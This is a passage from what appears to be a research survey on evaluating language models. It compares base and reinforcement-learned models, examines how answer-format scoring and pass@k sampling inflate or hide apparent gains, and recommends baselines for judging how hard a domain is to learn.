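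The end-of-pretraining checkpoint started at only 2.5% and averaged 82% after further training. This rise may not mean new ability. If the model had a 2.5% chance on every problem, its pass@64 would already be 80%. Mao and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so we can't tell how much of the gain the checkpoint could already have achieved with repeated sampling.

The same method can compare domains at equal pretraining compute. After 462 billion tokens, or roughly 1.9 × 10^22 FLOPs, reinforcement learning brought OLMo 2 to 97.5% on lookup questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on the word problems. The model could use facts given to it long before it could learn the arithmetic from rewards. These scores are the best of several runs, and picking the best run requires the answer key, so averages would make a better baseline.

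### Comparing siblings under the same prompt

Differences in testing can also create an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue that several papers on reinforcement learning underestimated their base models' performance. They say that training should at least improve performance more than putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gave base models and their reinforcement-learned versions the same prompts and scored each output twice. The first scoring used programs copied from public evaluation code, many of which look for the answer inside a LaTeX box. The second used one program that also accepted answers stated in the text. The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, tested on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The reinforcement-learned model in each pair had been trained with mathematics rewards.

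The average gain on these tests was 22.5 points under the public programs but only 4.0 points when the scoring accepted both forms, so 82% of the gain came from where the models wrote their answers. When language models read the responses independently, the figure was 77%. The average covers only comparisons with a clear gain, but including every comparison with a nonzero gain still gives 75%.

On MATH500 and GSM8K, both models put nearly all their answers in the box, so scoring programs that read only the box measured almost no gain from format. Careless scoring would therefore exaggerate post-training gains in knowledge more than in mathematics. Lyu found almost no format gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe, so the problem isn't universal.

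Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions across a wider range of language tasks. They instruction-tuned 90 models, using Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models. Only the base models' prompts included worked examples. The correlation suggests that tasks that are hard before tuning tend to stay hard afterwards, which supports using base models to rank tasks by difficulty. It can't show how much ability tuning adds, and the researchers found that the choice of tuning data also mattered.

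### Choosing a baseline

Scoring **a single answer** measures what general training leads a model to do reliably. This works in any domain that testers can score, but it is a poor guide to difficulty when models have ability they rarely use. Testers can reduce that problem with little effort by giving the model worked examples and accepting correct answers in any clear format.

**Drawing many samples** per problem tests whether a correct solution is within the model's reach. It also separates models that score near zero. Two models that solve each problem 0.1% and 0.5% of the time look the same on a short test, but their chances of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) are 23% and 72%. This baseline suits code and mathematics problems with answers that are hard to guess. It is useless for multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing finds the answer, and impractical for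 essays, which software can't reliably check. The many-sample curve needs to be kept separate from the single-answer curve.

**Light equal tuning** measures what a model can do once it has been shown how to approach the task. If suitable examples exist, it is usually the best of the three for estimating difficulty, because it removes most format problems without rewarding lucky guesses. The tuning has to be light because a set as large as the 600,000 mathematics examples used to correct for hidden task data probably teaches the subject too. Setting the same limit in advance for all models and domains, perhaps a few hundred examples or trained parameters, would reduce how much the tuning can teach. The models should also have low targeting grades, or the tuning will bring out what their developers put in.

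There is much stronger evidence that a domain itself is hard to learn at a given level of compute when the midpoint stays late after light tuning, and even hundreds of samples contain few correct solutions, than when only the single-answer midpoint is known to be late.
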